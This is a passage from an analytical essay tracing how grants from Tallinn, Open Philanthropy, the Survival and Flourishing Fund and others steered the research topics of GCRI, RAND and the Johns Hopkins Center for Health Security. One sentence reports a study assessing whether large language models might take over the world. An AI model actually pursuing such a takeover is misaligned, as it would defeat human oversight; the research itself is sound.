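The grants total $555,000, of which Tallinn gave $415,000 under his own name. McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave on the fund's advice, so his grant counts as linked money whatever his own views. The fund recommended nearly twice as much for GCRI as for CSER and its collaboration with the Berkeley charity, although GCRI was far smaller. The fund's list shows no grants to GCRI in 2025 or 2026, but it leaves out failed applications, so GCRI may have applied unsuccessfully or not applied at all.

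GCRI could have spent Tallinn's grants on volcanoes. Irlam's money was for AI.

### What GCRI published

Few institutes link their research focus to a funder as openly as GCRI did in its *2021 Annual Report* (2021), where Baum wrote that the year's research had "concentrated heavily on AI, thanks to funding from Gordon Irlam". All nine publications it reported were about AI.

Baum's own list of research publications covers the whole period, and sorting it by subject shows roughly how the topics changed. The last column counts only money given specifically for AI. It lists each grant under the years the money was meant for, or under the year of the grant if no year was named.

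| Years | Research publications | On AI | Money for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 3 | 1 | None |
| 2012–2016 | 26 | 2 at most | $100,000 |
| 2017 | 8 | 7 | $15,000 |
| 2018–2019 | 14 | 3 | $310,000 |
| 2020–2021 | 13 | 11 | $450,000 |
| 2022–2024 | 10 | 3 | $200,000 |

The numbers are small, and the list includes book reviews, film reviews and Baum's dissertation but leaves out anything his colleagues published without him. Still, the share of work on AI rose sharply twice, each time a year or two after money for AI arrived, and then fell again.

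The delay between funding and publication matters here. In 2019, the first year Irlam's large gifts paid for, Baum published nothing on AI, and his research paper that year, on deflecting asteroids, had presumably been under way for some time. The projects GCRI had promised Irlam included corporate governance of AI, collective action among AI developers, and the tendency of AI ethics to consider only humans. Papers on all three appeared in 2021. The 2017 peak has a similar explanation, since it includes the model of how superintelligence might lead to catastrophe that GCRI had proposed to the Future of Life Institute.

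AI's share of publications fell less steeply after 2021 than it appears to in the table. Two papers on AI came out online in 2024 but are dated 2025. If they and a philosophical paper from the same year are counted under 2024, AI accounts for five of the thirteen publications in 2022–2024, still less than half its share in the previous two years.

### From five people to one

GCRI reached its largest size, five people, in 2021 and 2022. Its 2021 budget was about $400,000, and Baum expected the reserves to last until the beginning of 2023. De Neufville left at the end of 2021. McKenna Fitzgerald, the deputy director, and Andrea Owe, an ethicist hired in 2021 to lead a project on the ethics of AI, left about a year later, so only the two founders, Baum and Barrett, remained. Barrett went to the Department of Homeland Security in late 2024 and stayed on at GCRI only as an adviser, which left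 Baum.

In GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Baum took full responsibility for the decline and wrote that he had considered closing the institute. He also blamed a "siloed environment" in which people preferred work on single risks to GCRI's study of all of them together. The dates are consistent with the staff leaving because the money ran out, though Baum does not say this. Irlam's last listed gift was for 2022, and Tallinn's grant that year was only $15,000.

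GCRI had tried to avoid this. At the end of 2018, it published *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018 2019 updates* on the Effective Altruism Forum, asking readers for $1.5 million to pay its three leaders for three years and expand a little. It offered expertise on "the breadth of global catastrophic risks". Irlam and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together gave nearly $1.2 million over roughly those three years, more than half of it for AI alone.

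Baum has kept GCRI going with a new website, and he published sixteen commentaries between April 2025 and the start of July 2026. Only two were mainly about AI. Most concern American democracy, the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and how to make peace more likely. Baum (2026) also lists a symposium on world peace and a report, written with four colleagues, on how armed forces affect global catastrophic risk. He attributes his turn to writing about democracy to the 2024 US election, and says his career as an expert adviser to governments has in some respects contributed to democracy's decline. He mentions no donor for this work in his account, though one may exist.

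### How far the money set the topic

Baum's explanation in 2021 is the best evidence that funding set the topic, because he knew how the institute had made its decisions. But he also had a reason to thank a donor whose support he wanted to keep, so he may have exaggerated a little. The timing of the publications supports his explanation. GCRI's share of work on AI fell after ChatGPT made the subject front-page news at the end of 2022, when it should have risen if the institute had been following the growing interest in AI.

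The same thing seems to have happened with nuclear war. The Swedish charity paid GCRI in 2015 for a first assessment of its probability and impact, and in 2018 GCRI published one model of the probability and another of the impact. This suggests that small institutes write about what somebody will pay for. But Homeland Security paid $135,000 for work on emerging technologies, and little in Baum's list for those years looks like the result, though Barrett may have written it up elsewhere.

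The main objection is that GCRI itself sought money for AI work. Baum and Barrett wrote the proposal to the Future of Life Institute, and Baum had been publishing on AI since 2011. In 2018, before the first large gift, he published three papers on the subject. Irlam made that gift partly because GCRI had already done such work "on a very small budget" and was one of the few American organisations doing it. This is selection by funders, since Irlam found people who already cared about AI and paid them to do more work on it.

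GCRI's unrestricted funding supports the same conclusion. Irlam's gift covered about half of the 2021 budget, and general support could have covered the rest, yet GCRI reported no publications that year on any risk other than AI. It may have spent the general support on administration and on its programme for advising newcomers, which received 96 enquiries that year. Or Baum may have preferred to work on AI. Either way, Irlam's gifts can't explain all of GCRI's output in 2021.

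Selection explains why Irlam chose GCRI, but not why GCRI did less work on AI after his gifts stopped. Baum's interest in AI seems to have been fairly constant, but the amount of time he had funding to spend on it varied. The founders chose GCRI's range of subjects, and funding probably determined how much work it did on AI within that range.

It had less visible effect on the conclusions. The papers from Irlam's years do not fit the founders' programme well. Several criticise AI ethics for ignoring animals and ecosystems, a concern Owe and Baum already had, and one calls for environmental ethicists to take part. In 2024 Baum assessed whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, might take over the world. He compared them with seven characteristics that a takeover might need and found that the models of the time fell short on all of them. He still thinks an imminent takeover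 unlikely, though he notes "some worrying uncertainty", and many of the field's funders are more alarmed than he is.

That paper appeared after Irlam's listed gifts had ended, when GCRI had less to lose by disappointing him, which weakens it as evidence of independence. Some earlier work suited the donors better. Two of the 2018 papers treat doubts about superintelligence as something interested parties might exploit politically, or as a source of misinformation to correct. Baum could have sincerely held both views throughout, since one can think that sceptics are sometimes dishonest and also that today's systems are not about to take over.

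The result of comparing centres by origin would depend on the date of the sample. In 2015, a researcher would have found two risk analysts at GCRI, with no roots in effective altruism, writing about nuclear winter and emergency food. In 2021, the researcher would have found the same two people at an institute whose publications were nearly all about AI, which would look like strong evidence that outsiders give AI the same priority.

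## How grants pass from one funder to another

Jaan Tallinn's money almost certainly funded four of the grants to CSER and GCRI, worth $180,000 in total, which seem to have no individual donor because they came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own account. According to the fund, Tallinn had given money to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that also worked with CSER, and in 2019 the charity passed on about $2 million to start the fund. The fund keeps a donor-advised account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The foundation legally owns the account, and the donor only recommends where the money should go. An institute that received one of these grants could therefore truthfully report it as a gift from the foundation.

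The sums are consistent with this explanation, since the grants listed from the fund's account in 2019 add up to $1.8 million, slightly less than the Berkeley charity had passed on. Counting these grants as Tallinn's raises his support for GCRI through the fund from $415,000 to $505,000. It also means he supplied all $292,000 that the fund recommended for CSER and its collaboration with the Berkeley charity.

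### The 2015 programme

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, and Elon Musk then promised it $10 million for research to keep AI beneficial. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that $6 million of this was for a first round of grants, which the institute had to pay out evenly over three years. This schedule was awkward because some applicants wanted money for only one or two years.

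Open Philanthropy followed the applications closely, intending to add money if good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Around May it told the Future of Life Institute to expect at least $1 million, and it eventually gave $1,186,000. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* announced that 37 winners, chosen from nearly 300 applicants, would share about $7 million. The institute kept the other $4 million of Musk's gift for later work. Its current page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total for the same 37 winners as $6.5 million, perhaps because some teams received less than first planned.

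There are two ways to work out whose money a team received. Open Philanthropy supplied about 16.5% of the combined pot, so a $100,000 grant such as GCRI's would contain about $16,500 from Open Philanthropy and the rest from Musk. But in a later review, Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the 37 projects fell below the cutoff when it decided to contribute. By that measure, it paid for those eight grants in full and contributed nothing to the other 29. Even this is uncertain, because without Open Philanthropy's money the institute might have funded the eight anyway by cutting the other grants. Open Philanthropy did not name the eight, so its share of GCRI's grant could be anything from nothing to $100,000.

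Open Philanthropy also influenced grants that Musk paid for, which a list of donors would not show. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and joined the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy thinks the ten would probably have failed without him.

The largest award to involve CSER is also easy to miss, because its entry suggests that all the money went to Oxford. The institute recommended $1.5 million for a "Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence" and listed it under Nick Bostrom at Oxford, without mentioning Cambridge. Elsewhere in the same announcement, it described an "Oxford-Cambridge research center". At 2015 exchange rates $1.5 million was about £1 million, so this must be the joint grant that CSER announced that July.

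Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, helped run the programme and was one of Open Philanthropy's main contacts for its grant. He was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. Beckstead was still a research associate at Bostrom's institute, where five of the applicants worked or had worked. He was also a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had two proposals in the competition. MIRI also had two proposals. Its former director had become an analyst at GiveWell, then Open Philanthropy's parent, and its director at the time shared a house with two other GiveWell analysts.

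Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties itself, explaining that its staff overlapped with the effective-altruist community, many of whose members know each other socially or through work. Dewey later became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk and, in that job, helped to assess the programme that Dewey had helped to run. In the assessment, Open Philanthropy found that eight grants had gone to effective altruists who would probably have done similar work anyway. It also worried that some academics had relabelled existing research as AI safety.

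### From recipient to donor

The Future of Life Institute had itself depended on the other two funders. Besides Tallinn's early support, it received five general-support grants from Open Philanthropy after the 2015 programme, totalling $726,000, the last in 2020. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $640,000 for it in 2019 and 2020, most of it from Tallinn.

By 2023, Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift had enabled the institute to give money through the same fund that had recently supported it. In the second half of 2023, the institute contributed $1,548,000 to four organisations, and Tallinn gave the same four $251,000.

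In 2024 the institute put $1 million into a special round for research on controls built into AI chips. All of it went to universities and non-profit institutes, while Tallinn's $2.7 million in the same round went to companies. This split may not reflect a disagreement about the research, since a charity can find it difficult to fund a company and a private donor has more freedom.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund reaches a decision

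The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund" because it mainly organises applications and advice for donors, who then give the money. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked at MIRI and co-founded the Berkeley charity, set it up with Tallinn's support. Critch also helped develop its method, the S-Process (the S stands for "simulation").

An applicant first asks for a speculation grant, which is an advance from someone the fund has given a small budget. Only applicants who get one are guaranteed consideration in the main round, though an evaluator can let others in.

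The evaluators, called recommenders, then draw a curve for each applicant they want to support, showing how much good the next dollar would do as the grant grows. A recommender might think that a small institute's first $50,000 would keep it open and that anything beyond $300,000 would do little good. The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their curves. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how much money he would entrust to each.

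The software then works out the grants by having each recommender in turn give a little money to whichever applicant has the highest remaining value on that recommender's curves, until the money runs out or nothing seems worth funding. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund also used a simulated recommender that averaged the views of the other twelve. Tallinn could adjust the final amounts.

Because the recommenders don't vote, an applicant needs only one enthusiast among them, not a majority. In 2025 MIRI was recommended for $1,607,000, of which $1,561,000 came from the three recommenders in the Freedom Track. The six in the Main Track recommended only $46,000, though two of them, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, help run MIRI and may have had to recuse themselves. Still, a grant in Tallinn's name may reflect one recommender's opinion more than his own.

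The recommenders also have little time. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has taken part in four rounds, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the latest round had over 200 applications and recommenders were supposed to spend 30 hours on it. That is about nine minutes per application, including meetings. Mowshowitz spent longer, in some past rounds several times as long, and already knew many of the applicants. Recommenders with so little time will probably rely on what they already know, which favours organisations with a history in the field.

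The Survival and Flourishing Fund named Tallinn as the only funder when it invited applications for 2026. By the time it published the results, Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, had joined him. Moskovitz gave to 70 of the 115 recipients listed for the main round, and Tallinn supported all 70 as well. Moskovitz's grants total about $29 million. Tallinn's total about $25 million, plus up to $9 million in matching pledges, which he pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. A researcher who treated the whole round as Tallinn's money would attribute nearly half of it to the wrong donor.

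### Fiscal sponsors and a chain of four names

Many recipients are too small or too new to be registered charities, so they use a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers the money for them, usually for a fee. GCRI, for example, uses Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs. In 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, received Tallinn's grants for Apollo Research and Epoch AI, two groups that study advanced AI.

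A project's sponsor can also change. In 2025 the charity Ashgro received the money for AFFINE, a network of theoretical AI researchers. The first list of grants for 2026 gave AFFINE's sponsor as the Beacon Institute for Global Catastrophic Risk, and a later version by the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it as Principles of Intelligence.

A sponsor's name is weak evidence about lineage. Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs sounds unconnected with AI, but it has passed on hundreds of thousands of dollars of Tallinn's money. The American arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism received a 2022 grant for the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. That grant proves little beyond an administrative arrangement, although the Centre's name suggests a closer connection.

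A search by name can miss grants. For example, the fund has listed the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that advises on extreme risks, under two names, with three donors and two receiving charities.

| Round | Name in the list | Donor and amount | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, first half | Alpenglow Group Limited | Tallinn, $1,013,000 | Centre for Effective Altruism |
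| 2021, second half | Alpenglow Group Limited | Tallinn, $885,000 | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2022, first half | Alpenglow Group Limited | Tallinn, $908,000 | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2023, second half | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Future of Life Institute, $769,000; Tallinn, $60,000 | Founders Pledge |
| 2024 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Tallinn, $1,083,000 | Founders Pledge |
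| 2025 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Tallinn, $527,000, plus up to $38,000 in matching money | Founders Pledge |
| 2026 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Tallinn, $429,000, plus up to $650,000 in matching money; Moskovitz, $3,000 | Founders Pledge |

The $769,000 from 2023 probably began as Buterin's cryptocurrency. He gave it to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, and the institute sold most of it. Two years later the institute joined a round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommenders compared the think tank with other applicants. The grant then went to Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, and from there to the think tank. The think tank's accounts would have shown a payment from Founders Pledge, while the fund's list gives the Future of Life Institute as the donor. A reader would have to know how the institute got rich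 to connect the grant to Buterin, and the connection would still be an inference because the institute had other income.

Buterin attached no conditions to his gift, so he didn't choose the think tank. The people who chose it worked through an institute that Tallinn co-founded and a fund that Tallinn started. They matter more than Buterin for finding out who could have influenced the think tank's priorities, so identifying him as the original donor doesn't settle whether this was linked money. This problem doesn't arise with Tallinn's own grants, because he is both the donor and the person who started the fund.

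### One source or several

A centre's grants from Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy count as three separate endorsements only to the extent that the funders are independent of one another. Since 2023, it has become harder to tell one funder's money from another's.

In 2023 Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, held its own grant round, Lightspeed Grants. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* named Tallinn as its main funder. He then asked for its grants to be included in the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) total, so the $21.29 million in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* for the second half of that year includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed. Adding the Lightspeed and SFF totals counts that money twice. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for grant seekers, warns that its own table has the same problem.

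Some pooled funds mix linked money with money from other sources. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million supported by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several foundations and Tallinn. A grant from that fund is partly linked money, but the recipient would find it hard to work out what share is linked.

Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone Infrastructure, launched a larger platform in July 2026. *Lightcone Commons* (2026) explains that any donor can join after an introductory call, follow the platform's evaluators or bring their own, and withdraw before the end of the round. Habryka's tentative list for the first round included $10 million from Tallinn, if others gave as much, and about $5 million from Moskovitz. Two anonymous donors had together offered more than $5 million, which nobody outside the platform can classify.

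The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which both make grants mainly on AI, planned to add about $2 million each to the platform. Tallinn had given the Long-Term Future Fund nearly $2.8 million between 2021 and 2023, and had given the AI Risk Mitigation Fund $530,000 in 2024. The two funds may have spent all of that money since, but some of what they add could have come from Tallinn.

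On this platform, donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If Tallinn had $10 million to spend and Moskovitz $5 million, and both wanted a project to receive up to $90,000, Tallinn would pay $60,000 and Moskovitz $30,000. If Tallinn wanted it to receive up to $120,000, he would pay the last $30,000 alone. Donors can also let an evaluator choose for them. If both men relied on Mowshowitz, who agreed to evaluate for the first round, he alone would choose a grant that both of them funded.

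The same people turn up in several of these places. Habryka has helped distribute over $150 million through Tallinn's fund, Lightspeed and the two AI-focused funds that planned to join the platform. His organisation received about $3 million from Moskovitz in 2026, and $178,000 plus a matching pledge from Tallinn. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's first manager, was a recommender for Tallinn's money in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists among the recommenders Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, and Scott Alexander, probably the best-known rationalist blogger after Yudkowsky.

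These ties make the funders' agreement weaker evidence than the agreement of three funders who had never met. They don't prove that the funders copied their priorities from each other, because people who had separately concluded that AI was the greatest danger would also look for each other's advice, hire each other and share costs.

The funders do disagree, sometimes by a lot. After the 2015 programme, Open Philanthropy thought it probably wouldn't have wanted to fund any of the six policy and strategy projects directly. It had also complained that the Future of Life Institute, while seeking money from it, gave an inflated impression of how many proposals were very strong. The review panel rejected at least four of the ten proposals that Open Philanthropy's adviser, Amodei, had helped into the second round.

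In the 2026 round, Tallinn gave Oath Technologies $2,732,000 and Moskovitz gave it $243,000. Dovetail, a research group, got $19,000 from Tallinn and $1 million from Moskovitz. In 23 of the 70 grants they shared, one man gave at least ten times as much as the other, not counting matching pledges. Some of these gaps may reflect a division of labour. Moskovitz gave nothing to METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, while Tallinn gave it $775,000 and pledged up to $1,426,000 more. Moskovitz may have thought that such an organisation could get enough money elsewhere, including from Coefficient Giving.

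Habryka writes that Tallinn has also tended to recruit advisers with quite different views and give them a lot of latitude, which has led to grants for longevity research and for campaigns to give rivers legal rights. In 2024 and 2025 Tallinn paid for separate tracks on fairness and freedom. The three Fairness Track recommenders for 2025 included critics of AI's present harms, and they backed a laboratory at Cornell that nobody else supported. But they directed only $1.8 million, compared with about $14 million for the Freedom Track and $15 million for the Main Track.

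Most of these disputes are about who can best reduce the risk from AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts about $29 million of that year's $34.3 million under AI and about $2.5 million under biosecurity. The recommenders also differed over how to divide money between the two causes. The Main Track recommended nearly $2.2 million for SecureBio and SecureDNA, which work to prevent engineered pandemics, while the Freedom Track recommended $77,000 and the Fairness Track recommended nothing. In 2026 Moskovitz gave the same two organisations about $1.6 million, and Tallinn gave them $61,000. Both donors still gave much more to AI than to biosecurity in that round.

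The founder-effect hypothesis is about AI's rank among existential risks, so it is safer to treat the three funders as one source with some internal disagreement when testing it. A centre that moves from Tallinn's money to Moskovitz's hasn't become independent. The funders are closer to separate sources on how to deal with AI, and a group that one considers useless may impress another. This gives recipients some freedom, but less to a centre that wants to leave AI altogether. In 2025 such a centre would have had to compete for the roughly $3 million that Tallinn's fund gave to everything except AI and biosecurity, and that money also had to pay for longevity, fertility and forecasting.

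## Institutions founded outside effective altruism

Five obvious candidates for a comparison by origin are the RAND Corporation, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Global Challenges Foundation and the Millennium Project. People from other fields founded all five, and only the Global Challenges Foundation is younger than MIRI. RAND and the Johns Hopkins centre later received tens of millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. The other three have been funded mainly by other sources, though each has had some tie to the field's founders.

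### RAND

RAND began as a research project for the US Air Force, became an independent non-profit in 1948 and became known for its work on nuclear strategy. In the mid-1950s its researchers also helped write the Logic Theorist, a program that proved mathematical theorems and is often called the first working AI. RAND therefore became interested in AI without the influence of effective altruists, but it is less clear whether it would have studied AI as a possible cause of catastrophe without them.

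RAND's first grant from what became Open Philanthropy paid for a study of cannabis. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring a report on legalisation but set aside no money for it, and officials could find only $20,000. Beau Kilmer of RAND thought a useful study would cost at least $123,000 and had asked other foundations without success, so Good Ventures paid the missing $103,000. Open Philanthropy expected that cheaper and probably less experienced researchers would otherwise write the report. This is normal for RAND, which describes its topics as "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests".

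Most of RAND's clients are in government. RAND had revenue of $555.7 million in the year to September 2025, of which $426 million came from contracts and grants, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*. Federal agencies supplied 92% of the part earned in the United States.

Jason Matheny became RAND's president in July 2022, and Open Philanthropy made its first large gift to RAND nine months later. Matheny had published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction in 2007, before effective altruism had a name. He was later the founding director of a technology think tank at Georgetown University, which started with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, and then worked on technology policy in the White House. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) calls him a "luminary in the effective altruist community". The gifts below are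 listed in two series of grant pages, both titled *RAND Corporation*, one from Open Philanthropy and one from Good Ventures.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Training in technology policy and a research fund |
| May 2023 | $14 million | Biosecurity |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training in technology policy and a research fund |
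| After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training, research, RAND's graduate school and a centre for China studies |

These six gifts total $41 million, and there was at least one more, in July 2024. Politico reported the biosecurity gift as $10 million, but Open Philanthropy lists it as $14 million, perhaps because it added to the gift later. Matheny could spend all six as he saw fit, and Open Philanthropy said it had been impressed with his earlier work in government and at Georgetown, so it was backing him at least as much as RAND.

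In the year to September 2024, the October and April gifts came to $13 million, about 2.5% of RAND's revenue. But RAND received only $32.7 million in contributions that year, so the gifts made up 40% of contributions if it recorded both there. The higher figure is more relevant to the founder effect because RAND uses gifts to study questions that are too big, complex or new for its clients, while contracts pay for questions that clients have already asked. RAND used to have little gift money. *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy's Most Important Partners*, written before the large gifts, put its philanthropic contributions at $9.9 million. Open Philanthropy's first gift under Matheny was more than half that amount.

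Contributions then roughly tripled to $96.7 million in the year to September 2025. The $6 million and $2.5 million gifts probably fall in that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended $1 million of Tallinn's money for RAND's technology centre in 2025, plus a matching pledge of $22,000. Even counting all of this money, about $87 million came from donors whom the accounts don't identify. Some of that could be unpublished grants from Coefficient Giving, and some may have nothing to do with AI, so nobody outside RAND can work out the linked share from these figures.

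The change in RAND's work is easier to see. RAND set up a division for global and emerging risks, with one centre for technology and security and another called the Meselson Center. A Center on AI, Security, and Technology has since replaced both. RAND says the new centre's subjects include the security of advanced AI systems, the computing power those systems need, and the misuse of AI to make biological weapons. The centre also studies how to contain pandemics, and "mirror life", a potential form of life built from mirror-image molecules that might endanger all other life. It runs one project jointly with METR, which has also received money from Tallinn. Donors fund much of the centre's research, and RAND chooses the topics.

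RAND's research spending rose by $69 million between 2024 and 2025, while its income from contracts and grants stayed almost flat. Donors therefore probably paid for a good part of the growth, though RAND's accounts don't separate AI from other subjects. The accounts might also leave out some of the support. Open Philanthropy has paid for AI fellows at RAND through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a charity that pays the salaries of technology advisers in Washington, and salaries paid by another charity may not be listed among RAND's contributions.

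Politico found critics who thought such money was distorting policy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued that Congress gives technology so little attention that worries about the distant future will crowd out concern about the harms AI already causes. The article's best example was Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist and well-known effective altruist who had worked in the White House with Matheny. In April 2023, the month of the first AI gift, Alstott circulated a proposal to license advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He stressed that the proposal was not a RAND report.

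RAND replied that strict rules prevent any funder from influencing its findings, and that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other harms at the same time. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said that many of the groups it funds on AI policy don't particularly share its worries about catastrophe. Both replies are about what researchers conclude. Even if both are right, funding could still affect what researchers study. RAND might report its findings on AI honestly and still produce many more of them because a funder paid for the work.

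The government also paid RAND to study extreme risks in this period. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), written for the Department of Homeland Security under a 2022 law, covered AI, asteroids, nuclear war, sudden climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. By then, RAND's president had cared about extinction for at least fifteen years, and linked money had helped to support some of RAND's AI experts. A researcher who classed the assessment by its sponsor would miss both facts and count it as independent work.

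The order of events suggests that Matheny's appointment did more than the gifts to bring RAND into the field. RAND's trustees chose him before the large gifts, and the donors trusted him because they knew his work. ChatGPT came out four months after he started, so any think tank that advised the Pentagon would have wanted more AI researchers. Under another president, RAND would probably have hired some, but it might have lacked the money to choose its own topics and might not have put biosecurity and AI security at the centre of a new division.

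### The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security

D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in 1998 to prepare the United States for biological attacks. The center has therefore been concerned with extreme events from the start. In 2005 it ran an exercise called Atlantic Storm, in which former senior officials played heads of state during a simulated terrorist attack with smallpox. Ten years later it asked experts how likely a biological attack was, and their answers differed considerably.

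The centre received its first large linked grant, $16 million over three years, in January 2017, after a smaller one the previous October. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) describes it as the funder's largest biosecurity grant up to then. It averaged about $5.3 million a year, as much as the centre's whole previous budget. Open Philanthropy expected the budget to rise to only about $8 million, because some of the grant would replace other income. About $1.3 million a year replaced money from the centre's former host, a medical group in Pittsburgh. Another $1.5 million paid for the time of staff, so that they could stop taking on projects they considered less important. The rest was for new staff and direct project costs. Open Philanthropy would supply about two-thirds of the new budget.

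Open Philanthropy argued that its grant would make the centre more independent. The centre had relied on government grants and contracts, which took up its leaders' time and made it harder to give the government candid advice. Most of the new money had no conditions, so the staff could choose their own projects. The argument is reasonable if independence means independence from government. But a test of the founder effect requires independence from the founders and their donors, and the grant made the centre less independent of them.

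According to the grant page, Open Philanthropy thought the centre gave global catastrophic risks a lower priority than Open Philanthropy did. The centre planned to spend about a third of its money and staff time on these risks and two-thirds on general public health work. It was willing to take Open Philanthropy's advice throughout the grant, and the two would discuss which projects should come first. Open Philanthropy accepted the split because general work, such as detecting outbreaks early, would also help to stop the worst pandemics.

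Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, expected the grant to have a "transformative impact", according to the centre's *Open Philanthropy Project Awards $16 Million to Center for Health Security*. In May 2018 the centre ran another exercise, Clade X, with Open Philanthropy's support. In it, a fringe group releases an engineered virus that spreads around the world. The centre's earlier exercises had already featured terrorists with deadly viruses, so Clade X was a more extreme case of a familiar subject. The centre has since begun to address the danger that AI could help people design pathogens.

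In September 2019 Open Philanthropy gave it another $20.2 million over three years, and in 2023 a further $10 million, also over three years. The three main grants total $46.2 million. Few institutions that have depended so much on one donor for so long could lose that donor without shrinking.

The centre's experience is evidence about how money affects an institution's attention, but poor evidence about how institutions rank AI among other risks. A centre for health security doesn't compare AI with nuclear war or climate change, and it would probably put pandemics first whoever funded it.

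The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which the broadcaster Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn founded in 2001, would have been no better a choice. NTI received grants from Open Philanthropy in October 2017 and July 2018 to improve biosecurity and to develop an index of how well countries are prepared for epidemics. When NTI announced a third grant, it also announced that Jaime Yassif, who had been the Open Philanthropy officer behind the $16 million for Johns Hopkins, had joined its staff. A list of grants would show that Open Philanthropy funded both institutions, but not that the person who had judged one of them now worked for the other.

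### Lentzos's criticism of the money in biosecurity

In 2019, Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, objected to Open Philanthropy's growing role in the field. In *Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks?*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, she described a field that covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents, careless research and deliberate attacks. Global catastrophes are among the least likely of these dangers, but Open Philanthropy was putting large sums into work on them and drawing in many of the field's experienced researchers. Lentzos feared that heavy spending on one kind of risk might permanently change how the field thinks, what it studies and which policies it recommends.

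She also worried about accountability. Governments answer to their citizens, at least in principle, and bodies such as the World Health Organization answer to governments, but a private foundation answers to neither citizens nor governments. Open Philanthropy had become powerful in biosecurity so quickly that scholars had barely begun to examine its effects.

Effective altruists replied that nobody had to choose, since Open Philanthropy could be asked to pay for ordinary biosecurity as well. They also said that Lentzos seemed to regard the researchers as both highly intelligent and easily bought, and that perhaps the researchers had read Open Philanthropy's reasons and found them convincing. They argued that governments also steer research towards what they want and tend to plan for the next election, whereas a foundation can pay for work that will mostly benefit people who can't yet vote.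 They added that a very unlikely catastrophe may still deserve most of the attention if it would be bad enough.

The point about intelligent researchers is the weakest of these. A researcher with salaries to pay can change topic without being fooled or persuaded, as GCRI did when Gordon Irlam paid for work on AI. One effective altruist who talked to people in biosecurity found that they were glad to have a major new funder but wary of the sudden change in what they could most easily get money for. Some established researchers had turned to global catastrophes, which they thought were a legitimate subject but not so important that they should overwhelm the rest of the field.

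Lentzos held her view of the risks before she complained about the money. In a 2014 article in the Bulletin, she and two colleagues argued that synthetic biology is much harder than people suppose and that terrorists have little interest in biological weapons of mass destruction. In 2017 she criticised Bill Gates for drawing attention to terrorists and away from states. Whether Open Philanthropy was correcting a neglect or paying the field to study the wrong thing depends on whether she is right. Much of the dispute about money is therefore a dispute about probabilities, which tracing the grants can't settle.

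The Johns Hopkins grant supports a mild version of Lentzos's criticism. Open Philanthropy deliberately paid an established centre to do more on global catastrophes than it would have done without the grant. But two-thirds of the centre's work was to stay general, which is far from the takeover she feared. Her article also included no measure of how the field's publications had changed. A survey of leading researchers, which one of her readers suggested, would have been a good way to find out whether they thought the money had distorted their work.

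### The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

The Bulletin, which published Lentzos, is also a candidate for the comparison. Scientists in Chicago who had worked on the atomic bomb founded it in 1945. Since 1947 it has published the Doomsday Clock, which shows in minutes or seconds to midnight how close its experts think humanity is to destroying itself. Its funding has come from readers' donations and from grants by foundations such as the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation, neither of which belongs to effective altruism. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants from 2024 to 2026 include none to the Bulletin.

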